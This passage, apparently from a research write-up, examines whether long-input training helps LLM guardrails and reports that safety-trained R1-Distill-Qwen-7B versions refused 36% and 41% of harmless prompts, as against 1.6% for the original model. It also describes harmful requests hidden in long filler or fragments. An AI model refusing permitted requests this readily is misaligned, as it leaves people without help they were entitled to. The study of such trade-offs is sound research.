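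Training on long examples may also help guardrails. *AprielGuard*, whose training included inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, had high recall on long inputs and falsely flagged only 1% of safe ones. On its developers' own test, it therefore avoided the false alarms that chunking causes. The developers didn't train a comparison model on short inputs alone, so the effect of the long examples is unknown.

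Safety training can also make a model quicker to refuse in general. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Neither fulfilled any harmful request that was stated outright in a long text, but both were less reliable when they had to infer the request from fragments. They also refused 36% and 41% of harmless prompts on a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original model. A model that refuses this readily may respond to a weak harm signal with a refusal, even if it pays no more attention to the harmful words than before.

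Training can change attention, the threshold for refusal and the steps between them all at once, so we can't tell from better results on long inputs which of these had been at fault. A more informative experiment would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with filler and one without, and measure how much higher harmful words score than filler in the harm-detection heads. If training with filler counteracts dilution, this gap should be larger in the copy trained with filler, especially on long inputs. If only the threshold has moved, the gap should be the same in both copies, and the safer copy should also refuse more harmless requests.
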